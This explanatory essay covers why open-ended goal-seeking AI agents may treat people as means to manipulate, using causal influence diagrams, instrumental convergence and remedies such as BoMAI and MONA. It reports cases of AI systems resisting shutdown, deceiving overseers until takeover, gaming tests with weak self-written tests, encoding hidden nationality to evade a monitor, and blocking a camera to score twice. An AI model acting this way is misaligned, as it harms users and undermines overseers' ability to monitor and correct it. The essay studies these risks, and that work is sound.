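# Why an open-ended goal-seeking system might treat people as something to manipulate

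## The claim and where it comes from

Much work in artificial intelligence aims to build agents, which are systems that perceive their surroundings and choose actions likely to advance some goal. Since about 1960, a series of writers has warned that such a system has, by default, no reason to treat people differently from anything else that affects its goal. If a person's choice affects the result, the system has as much reason to influence that choice as to adjust a valve or a price. This warning conflates several claims, some nearly trivial and others very strong.

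A video service might use software to choose what each viewer sees next, with the single task of increasing the hours people watch. The software cannot do this directly, because viewers decide after each video whether to keep watching. It can offer something the viewer will enjoy. It can also lead the viewer into a very long series and rely on the sunk cost fallacy, the reluctance to abandon something one has already put time into. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives this second method as an example. Both methods increase the hours watched, and nothing in the task favours the first over the second.

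The software is the agent. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell applies this word to robots, corporations, nations and thermostats, and notes that in AI it does not imply acting on someone else's behalf. The agent's environment is everything outside it that its model of the world describes, including the viewer and the catalogue of videos. Hours watched is the final goal, which the agent values for its own sake. Keeping one viewer from switching off at eleven is an instrumental goal, which the agent pursues only because it adds to the hours. The agent controls the viewer's decision to the degree that it can bring about the decision it aims for by choosing what to show. The goal is open-ended because it sets no limit on how many hours are enough, how long to go on raising them, or which means the software may use. The goal "Get this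 viewer to the end of tonight's film, using only the trailer" would be limited in all three ways.

### Two senses of "manipulate"

In engineering, to manipulate a variable is to adjust it, as a thermostat adjusts the temperature of a room. In that sense, the software manipulates its viewers whenever its choice of video changes what they do, even when it shows a good documentary to someone who wanted one. In the narrower moral sense, to manipulate a person is to influence them as a means to one's own goal, in ways that bypass or subvert their judgement. Showing that software manipulates people in the engineering sense does not show that it manipulates them in the moral sense, which is easy to miss because English uses the same word for both.

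People disagree about what counts as manipulation in the moral sense, even when only humans are involved. Carroll and colleagues reviewed the philosophical and technical definitions and found that they depend on incentives, intent, covertness and harm.

Roughly, a system has an incentive to influence a person when doing so raises the reward it receives in training. Causal modelling defines this more exactly as an instrumental control incentive, which exists for a variable when the agent's choice of action affects the agent's expected utility (its average score, weighted by probability) through that variable. The viewer's decision to keep watching clearly meets this definition. But a system may not act on an incentive, because it had too little data or training, or because training settled on another strategy that worked well enough.

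Intent is meant to pick out the systems that reliably act on their incentives. Carroll and colleagues adopt a definition under which a system intends an influence if one can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how the influence affects its objective. They add that this implies nothing about whether the system has a mind. One way to test for intent, from earlier work by co-author Henry Ashton, is to ask whether the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause the result, and benefited from it. If the video software recommended the long series once, while trying out recommendations at random, it would seem to have influenced the viewer by accident.

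Covertness is the degree to which the person is unaware of how the system is trying to change them. It distinguishes manipulation from persuasion and coercion. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion if the person knows about it and assents, and coercion if the person knows about it but does not assent. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, since one can also manipulate people with truths, for instance by telling someone about recent plane crashes to keep them from flying.

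Harm is the hardest part to establish. To say that the long series harmed the viewer, we have to compare them with how they would have been without it, and there is no neutral baseline. Without the recommender, the viewer might have had random videos, a competitor's service, or no platform at all. Some researchers avoid the problem by counting all intentional influence as manipulation, but that includes software that chooses the order of a pupil's maths exercises, which would be useless if it did not change what the pupil believes. The definition of manipulation as bypassing a person's judgement therefore leaves open how much further harm, if any, the person must suffer.

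### People in the argument, from Wiener to Russell

The mathematician Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, published an early form of the worry in *Science*. *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) describes an imaginary bottle factory programmed for maximum productivity, whose owner is bankrupted by a mountain of unsalable bottles before learning that production should have stopped six months earlier. The factory does not use the owner to reach its goal. The owner's ruin is what the later literature calls a side effect, a change that an agent causes but that does not help it reach its goal. In Wiener's account, people mainly set the purpose and are too slow to correct it, so they need to check beforehand that "the purpose put into the machine" is the one they actually want. People come closer to being instruments in one passage, where Wiener compares the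 intelligent machine to a clever Greek slave in a Roman household, who must often have dominated the master's actions instead of obeying the master's wishes. "Complete subservience and complete intelligence do not go together," he wrote. The slave steers the master, which the bottle factory does not do, but Wiener does not explain what would make a machine behave like the slave.

In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), published in conference proceedings in February 2008, the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves, guard their goals, protect themselves and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and defined them as present "unless explicitly counteracted", so his thesis is about what systems do by default. In a talk on the paper, transcribed as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), he gives the example of a chess-playing robot. The robot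 can't play chess if it is switched off, so it will try to stop anyone from unplugging it. More space, time, matter and energy would serve almost any goal, and the robot does not "a priori care about who you hurt" in getting them. A later summary on Omohundro's site Self-Aware Systems, *Rational agents have universal drives* (2013), adds a person who would like the robot to play checkers as well. The robot resists because the change would mean less chess. In these examples, people are obstacles to the robot, owners of things it can use, and a possible source of changes to its goal.

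Omohundro's argument about the chess example requires a system whose model of the world includes the person who could unplug it. An ordinary chess program only searches through board positions, so by the definition above, plugs and people are not in its environment. *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from the Utrecht University site Responsible Intelligent Systems, takes Omohundro to be describing AIs of the kind that already exist, and on that reading the example does look fanciful. But Omohundro's wording points to a "sufficiently powerful" system that acts in the world and can model the future effects of its actions.

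Writing in 2008 on AI as a global risk, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that an AI need neither hate nor love people to destroy them, because it may have another use for the atoms in their bodies. *Humans evolved to be selfish, aggressive, and greedy*, on the companion site to the book he published with Nate Soares in 2025, restates the point with the example of a chess AI, which can crush an opponent without feeling competitive. It says the danger lies in securing resources, whatever the motive. This claim goes further than Omohundro's in how little malice it requires. It is also the furthest of these claims from manipulation in the moral sense, since an agent that wants a person's atoms has no use for the person's judgement.

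The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the idea its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He begins with the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so knowing that a system is intelligent reveals little about what it wants. His instrumental convergence thesis makes some prediction possible. It holds that attaining certain instrumental values would make an agent more likely to achieve its goal across many situations and "a wide range of final goals", so these values are "likely to be pursued by many intelligent agents". Bostrom lists self-preservation, keeping one's final goals intact, cognitive enhancement, better technology and the acquisition of resources. He avoids the word "drive" because it suggests an inner urge, and people can pursue a convergent instrumental goal, such as filing a tax return in a modern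 society, without feeling any urge to do so.

Bostrom's list does not include controlling people, but his conclusion discusses them using the example of an agent whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Such an agent would often have reason to acquire unlimited resources and to remove threats, and Bostrom adds in a footnote that human beings "might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources". In the same passage, he says the agent would promote human welfare if someone arranged matters so that doing so was its best way to get more decimals. It would stop as soon as it expected more decimals from destroying humanity than from cooperating.

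Russell applied the argument to machines with mundane jobs. In a *Scientific American* article that quotes Wiener's sentence about purpose, he described a robot whose sole directive is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch coffee if it is switched off, so it has a strong incentive to disable its own off switch, or even to kill anyone who might interfere. His 2019 book, *Human Compatible*, has a darker case, which Thorstad (2026) reproduces in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*. A superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives every living person several tumours, because that is the quickest way to run the trials. The system harms these people as a means to its goal, rather than as a side effect or because they are in its way.

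In his essay on the problem of control, which summarises the book's argument, Russell says that algorithms that select content for social media typically aim to maximise clicks or something similar. He writes that they will learn to manipulate users so as to make them "more predictable in their clicking behaviour", rather than merely fit recommendations to users' tastes. As in the case of the video service, the agent changes the person's own preferences. Russell predicts this without qualification, but Carroll and colleagues are more cautious. They report that changes to recommendation algorithms can affect moods, beliefs and preferences, and that platforms have had to push angry posts and clickbait down their rankings, as one would expect if the algorithms had learned to favour such material. However, the dynamics of social networks may explain part of the pattern, and outside researchers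 can seldom access the systems to check.

### Four claims of different strength

These texts contain at least four separate claims about people. The weakest is that people are available as means. If an agent's model of the world includes people, and its success depends on what they do, know or own, some of the ways to reach its goal involve them. This is true of the video software but not of a chess program that models only the board.

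Bostrom's thesis goes further, and the philosopher David Thorstad points out that it joins two claims with the word "implying". The first, which Thorstad calls Goal Realization, is that certain things would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of goals and situations. Applied to people, it means that controlling them would help with many final goals, including ones that have nothing to do with people, such as calculating pi. Goal Realization is a claim about what would be useful. Researchers have tried to formalize claims of this sort in mathematical results known as power-seeking theorems.

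Thorstad calls the part after the word "implying" Goal Pursuit, the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. This moves from what would help achieve goals to what agents will do. An agent can weigh several goals against one another, so it may not pursue everything that would be useful to it. Goal Pursuit also tends to rest on the assumption that artificial agents are well described as having goals and optimising for them, which Thorstad notes may not be obvious.

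The strongest claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, holds that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue certain things so far that success would result in the "permanent and existentially catastrophic disempowerment of humanity". Thorstad introduces it because the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's version of the best-known argument for existential risk from power-seeking AI requires a claim this strong to reach its conclusion. Software that learned to deprive its viewers of an hour's sleep would be a small instance of Goal Pursuit, while Bostrom's pi calculator, which wipes out humanity to compute more digits, would be a catastrophic one.

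## How planning by consequences makes people a means

The weakest of the four claims, that people are available as means, follows from a simple decision procedure. A planner that chooses by consequences has a model of its environment, a set of actions, and a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. It uses the model to predict the outcome of each action or sequence of actions. If an action could have several outcomes, the planner multiplies the utility of each by its probability and adds the products to get the action's expected utility. It then takes the action with the highest expected utility.

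People are in the model if what they do affects what happens next, and in the utility function if what happens to them affects the score. In the video service example, viewers are in the model, but the score counts only hours watched. Software that planned this way would consider a viewer's boredom or tiredness only as far as it changed those hours.

### A person on the short path

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) illustrates the problem with a simple numerical example. An agent is trying to reach an ice-cream cone before it melts. If it takes the long path, the cone melts before it arrives, and it gets a reward of only 1. The short path gives a reward of 10, but a person is standing in the way, beside a river. The agent can push the person into the river without penalty, which clears the path. This leaves four plans to compare.

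| Plan | Predicted result | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| Take the long path | The agent arrives late | 1 |
| Take the short path | The person blocks the way | 0 |
| Push the person, then take the long path | The person is in the river and the agent arrives late | 1 |
| Push the person, then take the short path | The person is in the river and the agent arrives in time | 10 |

A standard agent, meaning one that maximises its reward, pushes the person and gets a reward of 10. The push has value only because it opens the short path. The fall itself earns nothing, and pushing the person before going the long way earns no more reward than just going the long way, so an agent with no use for the short path would have no reason to push.

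Now suppose that a gate, rather than a person, blocks the short path, and that the agent can unlatch it without losing any value. The short path is worth 10 with the gate open and 0 with it shut, and the long path is still worth 1. Every number in the table stays the same, and so does the agent's choice, because the calculation doesn't include whether the obstacle is a person.

Unlike gates, real people can step aside when asked and can fight back, and a better model would include both. Suppose the agent can ask the person to move, the person agrees nine times out of ten, and after a refusal there is only time for the long path. Asking then has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 1 = 9.1. The agent still pushes, because pushing is worth 10. But if one push in five ends with both of them in the river and no ice cream, pushing is worth only 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the agent asks instead. It would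 go back to pushing if it met someone frailer. A planner like this can treat people differently from gates and still treat them only as means, much as Bostrom's pi calculator would cooperate with humanity for as long as cooperation helped it compute more decimals.

The obvious remedy is to penalise pushing. With a penalty of *p*, pushing the person and taking the short path is worth 10 − *p*, against 1 for the long path, so the agent's choice changes only when *p* is above 9. Farquhar and colleagues use a penalty of 11, which reduces the total for pushing to −1. With a penalty of 5, the agent would still push the person and get 5, like a driver who parks illegally and accepts the fine. The threshold also rises with the value of the cone at the end of the path. If the cone were worth 100, the penalty would have to be above 99.

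Farquhar and colleagues accept that a penalty works in a case this simple. They are more concerned with what they call delicate parts of the environment, such as a person's political beliefs, where it is hard to say what the reward should be and deliberate influence can easily do harm. A person clearly should not be in the river, but a designer who wanted to penalise bad influence on beliefs would first have to decide which beliefs people ought to have, and might have no right to decide that. Farquhar and colleagues instead propose a path-specific objective, which is meant to remove the agent's reason for using the person.

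### Drawing the decision as a diagram

Listing every plan is possible with one person and two paths, but impractical for a system that chooses posts for millions of people. Researchers therefore look for a way to tell, without working out the best plan, which parts of an environment an agent could have reason to control. Most of this work uses causal influence diagrams. Influence diagrams come from decision analysis, where Ronald Howard and James Matheson described them in 1984. In the causal version, every arrow points from a cause to its effect.

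A causal influence diagram has three kinds of node. Decision nodes stand for the agent's choices, utility nodes for what the agent is trying to maximise, and chance nodes for everything else in the model. An arrow from one node to another means the first directly affects the second, and the arrows may not form a loop. Arrows into a decision are called information links, because they show what the agent knows when it chooses. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) uses these diagrams to formalise the problem of getting an AI system to reveal what it knows.

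The ice-cream problem needs only three nodes if we treat the choice of a whole plan as a single decision. An arrow runs from the plan to the person's position, because some plans move the person. Another runs from the position to the reward, because the short path gives a reward only when it is clear. A third runs directly from the plan to the reward, because the two paths give different rewards even when the person stays in the same place. The diagram doesn't show the sizes of the rewards, so it would look the same if they were 3 and 4 instead of 1 and 10. Calculating anything requires adding the functions and probabilities that connect the nodes, which turns the diagram into a structural causal influence model.

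This makes it possible to define exactly what it means for an agent to have an instrumental control incentive. Carey, Langlois and colleagues (2020), in *The Incentives that Shape Behaviour*, gave the definition under the shorter name "control incentive", and *Agent Incentives* (2021), by Everitt and co-authors, gave it its present name. A policy is a rule that tells the agent what to decide given what it observes, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in expected utility. An agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable *X* if, for every optimal policy, there is some observation *o* that the agent could make and some alternative decision *d* for which

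$$V_{X \leftarrow d}(o) \neq V(o)$$

Here *V*(*o*) is the agent's expected utility under the optimal policy after it observes *o*. On the left, the agent still makes its best decision, but *X* takes the value it would have had if the agent had chosen *d*. If the two sides differ, some of the decision's effect on utility passes through *X*.

In the ice-cream problem, the best plan is to push the person and take the short path, for a reward of 10. Suppose the agent follows that plan, but the person's position is what it would have been if the agent had gone the long way. The agent then walks down the short path, finds the person still standing there, and gets 0. Because the reward differs, the agent has an instrumental control incentive on the person's position.

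The definition requires only that the two sides differ, so it also covers reasons to leave someone alone. Suppose the designer attaches the penalty of 11 to the person being in the river instead of to the push. The agent's best plan is now the long path, for a reward of 1. If the agent took the long path but the person were where a push would have put them, the agent would get 1 − 11 = −10. So there is still an instrumental control incentive on the person's position, although the agent now does best by keeping the person out of the river.

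### The criterion and why it holds

*Agent Incentives* gives a test that needs only the diagram. A diagram with one decision admits an instrumental control incentive on *X* exactly when a path that follows the arrows forwards runs from the decision through *X* to a utility node.

Carey and colleagues prove that an incentive requires a path from the decision to *X* and a path from *X* to a utility node. Without the first path, *X* takes the same value whatever the agent decides, so replacing it with its value under another decision changes nothing. Without the second, *X* may change, but the utility does not. In both cases the two sides of the definition are equal, so there is no incentive.

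The other half of the proof shows that any diagram with such a path can be given numbers that produce an incentive. Let the decision be 0 or 1, let every later node on the path copy the node before it, and set everything else to 0. The utility at the end of the path then equals the decision, so the best decision is 1. If the decision is 1 but *X* is given the value it would have had under a decision of 0, the utility falls to 0. The agent therefore has an incentive on *X*, at least with these numbers.

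Carey and colleagues illustrate the test with a lecturer deciding whether to put a lecture online, who wants the students to do well in an exam. The decision affects attendance, and attendance affects exam results, so the lecturer may have an instrumental control incentive on attendance. Illness also keeps students away, but the decision does not affect who falls ill, so the lecturer has no such incentive on illness. A lecturer who keeps the lecture offline so that students turn up is using their attendance as a means to better results. This is control in the engineering sense, and few people would call it manipulation.

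The same test applies to longer chains. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) diagrams a robot that fetches coffee, like the one in Russell's article. The robot has to get beans, operate the espresso machine and resist any attempt to switch it off before the coffee is ready. All of these steps lie on paths from its decision to the coffee. The diagram does not mark resisting people as a different kind of step from getting the beans.

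Ward and colleagues also told the language model GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", adding that the user would say this only after saying "monkey". GPT-4 reasoned in writing that it had to get the user to say "monkey" first, and suggested a breakfast with a fruit that monkeys famously like. The instruction had given it a simple causal model of the user, which it used to plan, treating the user's saying "monkey" as a means to its goal. The exchange shows that such a system can plan to reach a goal by influencing what a person says, but it gives little evidence about whether the system would look for such a route unprompted, because the researchers had supplied both the goal and the route.

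### Opinions on the way to clicks

Carey and colleagues apply the criterion to an algorithm that selects posts for a social media user, with the number of clicks over some period as its utility. The posts can change the user's opinions, which affect what the user clicks on. The diagram therefore has a directed path from the choice of posts, through the changed opinions, to the clicks, so it admits an instrumental control incentive on the user's opinions. Carey and colleagues suggest, for example, that a more emotional user may be easier to predict, and so easier to get clicks from. The user's original opinions also affect the clicks, but the algorithm has no incentive to control them because its posts cannot change what the user thought before seeing them.

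This supports a weaker form of Russell's prediction that such algorithms will make users more predictable. The diagram shows that an algorithm with this objective could gain clicks by doing so, but only if the posts really change opinions and the opinions change clicks. Carey and colleagues propose removing the incentive by breaking the link between opinions and clicks. The algorithm would instead be rewarded for the clicks that a model of the user's original opinions would predict.

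An incentive need not favour the worst way of acting on it. Ward and colleagues describe a recommender whose user prefers either comedy or drama, with equal probability. The recommender can work out which from the user's past behaviour. It can show comedy, drama or something addictive, and it gets 1 if the user watches and 0 otherwise. The user watches anything that matches their preference and anything addictive, so there are two best policies, always matching the preference and always showing addictive content. Both work through the user's decision to watch, on which the recommender has an instrumental control incentive. Both also earn 1 every time, so maximising the score gives no reason to choose between them.

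The tie breaks if the recommender has no information about which genre the user prefers. It can then match the preference only half the time, for an expected utility of 0.5, while addictive content still earns 1, so the addictive policy is best. If the user is instead immune to addictive content, a case Ward and colleagues also model, matching the preference is the only policy that works every time. The goal in both cases is to get the user to watch, but whether the best policy helps or exploits them depends on how much information the system has about their preference and how easily they get hooked.

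People can also end up on such a path when the system's only task is to make predictions. In *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019) consider a question-answering system that is rewarded when its answers turn out to be correct. If a respected system predicts that a company will go bankrupt within a week, investors may lose confidence, and the company may go bankrupt because of the prediction. The path runs from the answer, through what the investors do, to the reward. A system that planned along this path would have a reason to give the answer most likely to make itself true, even though its designers may have chosen a question-answering system because they expected it to have little influence on the world.

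### Wishes, means and side effects

Decision analysts had an older concept, the value of control, which is easy to confuse with an incentive to control. Everitt and colleagues describe the value of control of a variable as the most a decision-maker should pay a hypothetical wizard to control that variable in the best possible way. In 2019 they based their own concept, the intervention incentive, on this. Under their definition, an agent had an intervention incentive for any variable where the wizard's help would be worth something.

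Carey and colleagues pointed out a drawback of intervention incentives, which is that an agent can have one on something it cannot influence. A chess program would always do better if its opponent resigned at once, so it has an intervention incentive on immediate resignation even if it can do nothing to cause it. A variable needs only to affect the agent's utility to have value of control. For an instrumental control incentive, the agent's own decision must also be able to affect the variable.

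Whether people are a means to an agent's goal therefore depends partly on what the agent can do. If we gave the chess program a chat window, its messages might discourage the opponent into resigning, and the diagram would need a new arrow from the program's decision to the resignation. The program's goal would be the same, but the resignation would now be a possible means of achieving it. The same would be true if the program found some other way to reach the opponent.

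A side effect is an outcome that the agent's decision affects but that does not affect the agent's utility. Ward and colleagues give the example of Bob, who sets fire to his garage to collect the insurance money. The fire also destroys Alice's car. Bob knows it will, but his utility does not depend on the car. He has an instrumental control incentive on the insurance payment but not on the car.

Ward and colleagues connect this to intention with a test that needs no diagram. An agent intended an outcome if some other action would have been just as good for the agent, had that action been guaranteed to bring about the same outcome. Bob intended to get the insurance money, because he would have left the garage alone if he were sure to get the money anyway. He did not intend to destroy Alice's car, because he would still have started the fire if the car were sure to burn anyway. Ward and colleagues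 prove that intention has the same graphical criterion as an instrumental control incentive. The concepts still differ, since intention concerns why the agent chose its policy, while an incentive concerns what optimal policies would gain or lose through the variable.

The distinction doesn't change the damage to Alice, but it matters to anyone trying to prevent the next fire. Bob would move Alice's car first if it took no effort, because he gains nothing from its destruction, but he would reject any precaution that stopped him from getting the insurance money. An agent that harms people as a side effect will accept a harmless alternative that serves its goal equally well, while an agent that needs control over people will give up that control only for something that serves its goal at least as well.

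### What the criterion leaves open

In the theorem, "admits" means that some set of numbers would produce an incentive in a diagram with that shape, though the actual numbers may not. The ice-cream problem has the same diagram whether the penalty for pushing is 5 or 11. In both cases a path runs from the plan through the person's position to the reward, because the short route gives a reward only when it is clear. But the agent has an incentive on the person's position only when the penalty is 5. When it is 11, the agent takes the long route, which gives a reward of 1 wherever the person stands.

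Everitt and colleagues list this as a limitation of their approach, since a graph can overstate the number of incentives. They also suggest that such exceptions are rare. The statistician Christopher Meek had proved that when an ordinary causal graph allows variables to be statistically dependent, they are dependent for almost all choices of numbers. Everitt and colleagues thought a similar result could probably be proved for incentives by adapting his.

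If so, the more serious problem is that the criterion doesn't measure how strong an incentive is. If the penalty for pushing is still 11, but the long path is slightly faster when the person is out of the way, the reward for taking it might be 1.01 instead of 1. The agent then has an instrumental control incentive on the person's position, because the two rewards differ. It still won't push anyone, since it would lose 11 to gain 0.01. Formally, though, it has an incentive just as the agent that gained 10 by pushing does. To find out whether a real system has much to gain from controlling people, one has to estimate the rewards and penalties, which the diagram was meant to make unnecessary.

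The definition also assumes that the agent follows an optimal policy. Everitt and colleagues call this assumption "almost always unrealistic", but defend it as a description of what agents approach as they become more intelligent. A trained system can fall short of it by learning a different goal from the one its designers rewarded. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained to collect a coin in the video game CoinRun. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When experimenters moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end. A diagram of the training task would have shown the coin on the path to reward, and it would have been wrong about the trained agent's goal. An agent trained with coins in many places did learn to pursue the coin.

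An agent may still affect people when it has no incentive to. Carey and colleagues warn that one variable can act as a proxy for another, so that an agent controlling the first systematically changes the second. Stuart Armstrong and Rebecca Gorman took up the recommender diagram in *Counterfactual control incentives*, and Farquhar and colleagues credit them with identifying the general problem, which is that an agent may systematically influence a variable statistically linked to its utility without having any incentive to control it. Farquhar and colleagues imagine a user for whom the most interesting posts are also radicalising. A recommender that selected posts only for interest would radicalise this user as reliably as one with an incentive to do so.

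Finally, drawing the diagram requires knowing the causal structure, and a missing arrow can hide an incentive. Everitt and colleagues mention that the right sequence of moves in a Super Mario game can make the game run arbitrary code, which could in principle let a player rewrite the score. Few people diagramming the game would have included an arrow from the player's moves to the program that keeps the score. Arrows to people are at least as easy to miss, because a system's designers may not know what its outputs lead people to do. In *Enhancing LLM Agent Safety via Causal Influence Prompting* (2025), a language-model agent draws a causal influence diagram of its own decision, acts on it, and revises it after seeing what happens. People can check the diagram before the agent acts, but it will omit any effect on a person that the agent overlooks.

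## What changes when a goal or its time horizon has no limit

A diagram of an agent's decision can leave out people the agent affects, so designers would like a limit that removes the agent's reason to use people without having to list them in advance. They could limit what the agent can reach, how far ahead it counts results, or how much of its goal it tries to achieve.

### Few actions, many effects

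*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses "affordances" to mean the actions an agent can take and the outcomes it can bring about through them. Its example of an agent with none is a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but cannot act on the world. By contrast, the paper points out that a program on an isolated computer can still act through the people who operate it.

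A system that can only print text can still affect whatever its readers' actions affect. A reader may run the code it prints, take the medicine it recommends or pass its advice to a minister. Taking away a system's robot arms, bank account and internet connection therefore doesn't remove people from its plans. If its goal depends on anything outside the computer, its readers become its main means of pursuing that goal.

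Bengio and colleagues expect the same of an advanced AI that pursues its own goals before robots are common and dexterous. It would depend on people for physical work, energy and hardware. In a government or company with a strict hierarchy, it might need to persuade only the leaders, who direct everyone else.

Limiting where a system can act removes its reason to influence people only if the effects of its actions also stay within that limit. A chess program's moves normally have no effect beyond the game. But people mostly want text from a system so that they can act on it. If they never acted on it, the system would be safe but almost useless.

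### When influence pays for itself

Winning influence over someone often means giving up something now for a benefit later. Whether it is worthwhile then depends on the agent's horizon, which is how far into the future it counts the results of its actions. Suppose an agent runs a warehouse and scores 1 for each load it ships. It could spend this week winning the trust of a safety inspector, but it would ship 5 fewer loads as a result. From next week, the inspector would wave through one extra load a week.

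An agent that counts only the next 3 weeks would gain 3 loads for 5, so it leaves the inspector alone. Over 10 weeks it would gain 10, and winning the inspector over pays. If there is no end date, the answer depends on discounting, which means giving later results less weight. A discount factor of γ multiplies a result by γ for each week of delay, so the extra loads are worth

$$\gamma + \gamma^2 + \gamma^3 + \dots = \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}$$

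With a discount factor of 0.9, the total is 9 loads, more than the 5 lost, so the agent manipulates the inspector. With a factor of 0.8, the total is only 4, so it doesn't. The break-even factor is 5/6, or about 0.83. An agent with no end date will therefore still leave the inspector alone if it discounts future loads heavily enough. Without discounting, even a gain of a hundredth of a load per week would make up for the 5 lost loads after 500 weeks, and a lasting gain of any size would eventually make up for any fixed loss.

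Discounting affects which investments are worthwhile, but it doesn't make an agent stop investing. At a factor of 0.9, the benefit of winning over an inspector a year from now is worth very little today. But the agent discounts the effort by the same amount, so the benefit still outweighs it. Bostrom uses this argument to show that an agent could discount the future exponentially and still never stop colonising space. He accepts that a very high discount rate could discourage investment, as the factor of 0.8 does here. But even extreme impatience can't rule out influence that brings an immediate benefit. An agent that counts only today has a reason to flatter the inspector if a compliment would get a load through this afternoon.

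Bengio and colleagues describe the opposite extreme, an agent that counts its rewards "to the end of times". The agent is trained by reinforcement learning to choose the actions that bring the most reward, which is a number stored in a computer's memory. If it understood this, it could get the maximum reward at every step by overwriting the number. The researchers compare it to a bear cub that learns tricks for fish and, once grown, takes the fish from its trainer's hands. People might notice and switch the agent off, so it would benefit from making this less likely. Bengio and colleagues expect it to deceive people until it could take control, perhaps of much of the economy, to secure its electricity and spare parts.

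This conclusion depends on more than the horizon. The agent must also pursue reward itself, rather than the tasks that earned reward in training, and it must be able to take control. Bengio and colleagues describe reinforcement learning as maximising discounted rewards, and a discounting agent would assess a takeover much as the warehouse agent assesses the inspector. But a takeover would bring far more reward, so it might still be worth attempting unless the agent discounted very steeply or its horizon was too short for the plan. Bengio and colleagues list a short planning horizon among the ways to reduce the danger, but they note that much research is trying to lengthen it, because agents that plan further ahead can do more of the work people do now.

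### An agent in a sealed room

In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019) designed an agent that combines a short horizon with a physical barrier. The agent, BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), chooses its actions to maximise its reward in the current episode only. It runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back text and a reward between 0 and 1. Pressing the button to open the door ends the episode before the door opens, and any steps left in the episode earn 0.

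BoMAI maximizes only the current episode's rewards, which are all fixed before it can affect anything outside the room. It might be able to talk the operator into seizing a power station, but this would not increase those rewards. In the terms of the incentive criterion, no path runs from its actions through the outside world to the episode's rewards. Physical isolation alone would not ensure this, because the operator eventually leaves the room after reading everything BoMAI wrote.

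BoMAI must also believe that no such path exists, and it has to learn how the world works from experience. It considers many possible models of the world and acts on the most probable. Two models might fit its experience equally well, one in which its reward is the number the operator gives, and another in which its reward is whatever a memory cell holds. If it believed the second model, it might try to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator would start a process that alters the cell. Cohen and colleagues therefore make BoMAI favour models that need little memory during an episode. They assume that modelling the outside world as well as the room takes more memory than modelling the room alone.

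Given this assumption, they prove that with a strong enough penalty on memory, BoMAI will very probably end up with no reason to seek power outside the room. The proof also requires that the true world is among the models BoMAI considers and that nobody has tampered with the computer. For the period before then, they argue only informally that BoMAI would soon learn that opening the door ends its rewards. Nobody can build BoMAI, because it would have to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

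Even in theory, BoMAI has reasons to influence the operator. When the operator asks it to solve a problem, BoMAI gains by giving a convincing answer, whether or not it is correct. Cohen and colleagues think people could correct this by trial and error, for example by asking BoMAI in a later episode for the best argument against a new proposal. They also doubt that BoMAI could credibly demand high rewards by threatening to cause harm outside the room, because the operator could defeat the threat by doing nothing after leaving. If BoMAI convinces the operator to carry out a bad plan, the damage is a side effect that BoMAI has no reason to prevent.

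### Training for the next step only

Developers can apply a short horizon to existing systems by changing how they train them. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes one method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive later, whereas MONA gives it credit only for its immediate reward and an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the action will be in future. The overseer must score the action without seeing what it led to. If the warehouse used MONA, training would favour courting the inspector only if the overseer approved of it in advance.

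Farquhar and colleagues prove that a MONA agent has an instrumental control incentive on its current state, reward and approval, but not on later states or rewards. An agent trained with ordinary reinforcement learning has this incentive on all of them. They tested MONA in three settings where an agent could gain by using an early step to set up a later one.

In one experiment, a version of Google's language model Gemini wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. The researchers rewarded it for correct tests, but not for tests that covered the whole problem. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write very simple tests that bad code could easily pass. With MONA, it earned less reward in training, but its programs did better on separate, high-quality tests. The researchers had told the model that it was a bad programmer to leave room for improvement in training, and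 they think this affected its learning in subtle ways.

In another experiment, the model rewrote loan applications without the applicant's nationality, then decided each case from its own rewritten version. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers built the data so that nationality predicted the right decision every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Under ordinary training, the model learned to hide the nationality in its tone. It described a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113 as having a very low debt-to-income ratio. When the researchers changed only the nationality, to English, it wrote that the same figures left very little disposable income. With MONA, the applicant's nationality did not affect the model's decisions. The monitor may not be why the model hid the information, because in one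 run the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality and the ordinarily trained model still hid it.

The last setting was a simple grid world where an agent had to push a block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in, so an agent that first blocked the camera's view could score twice. Agents with longer horizons learned to do this, but the MONA agent did not. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, reports from the original team's published data that an ordinarily trained neural network cheated 91.5% of the time, and one trained with MONA never did. Heath then replaced the perfect approval scores with scores from a learned model. The best of these agents never cheated, but did the task as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% with perfect approval. Heath used very short training runs and attributes the poor result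 to too little learning.

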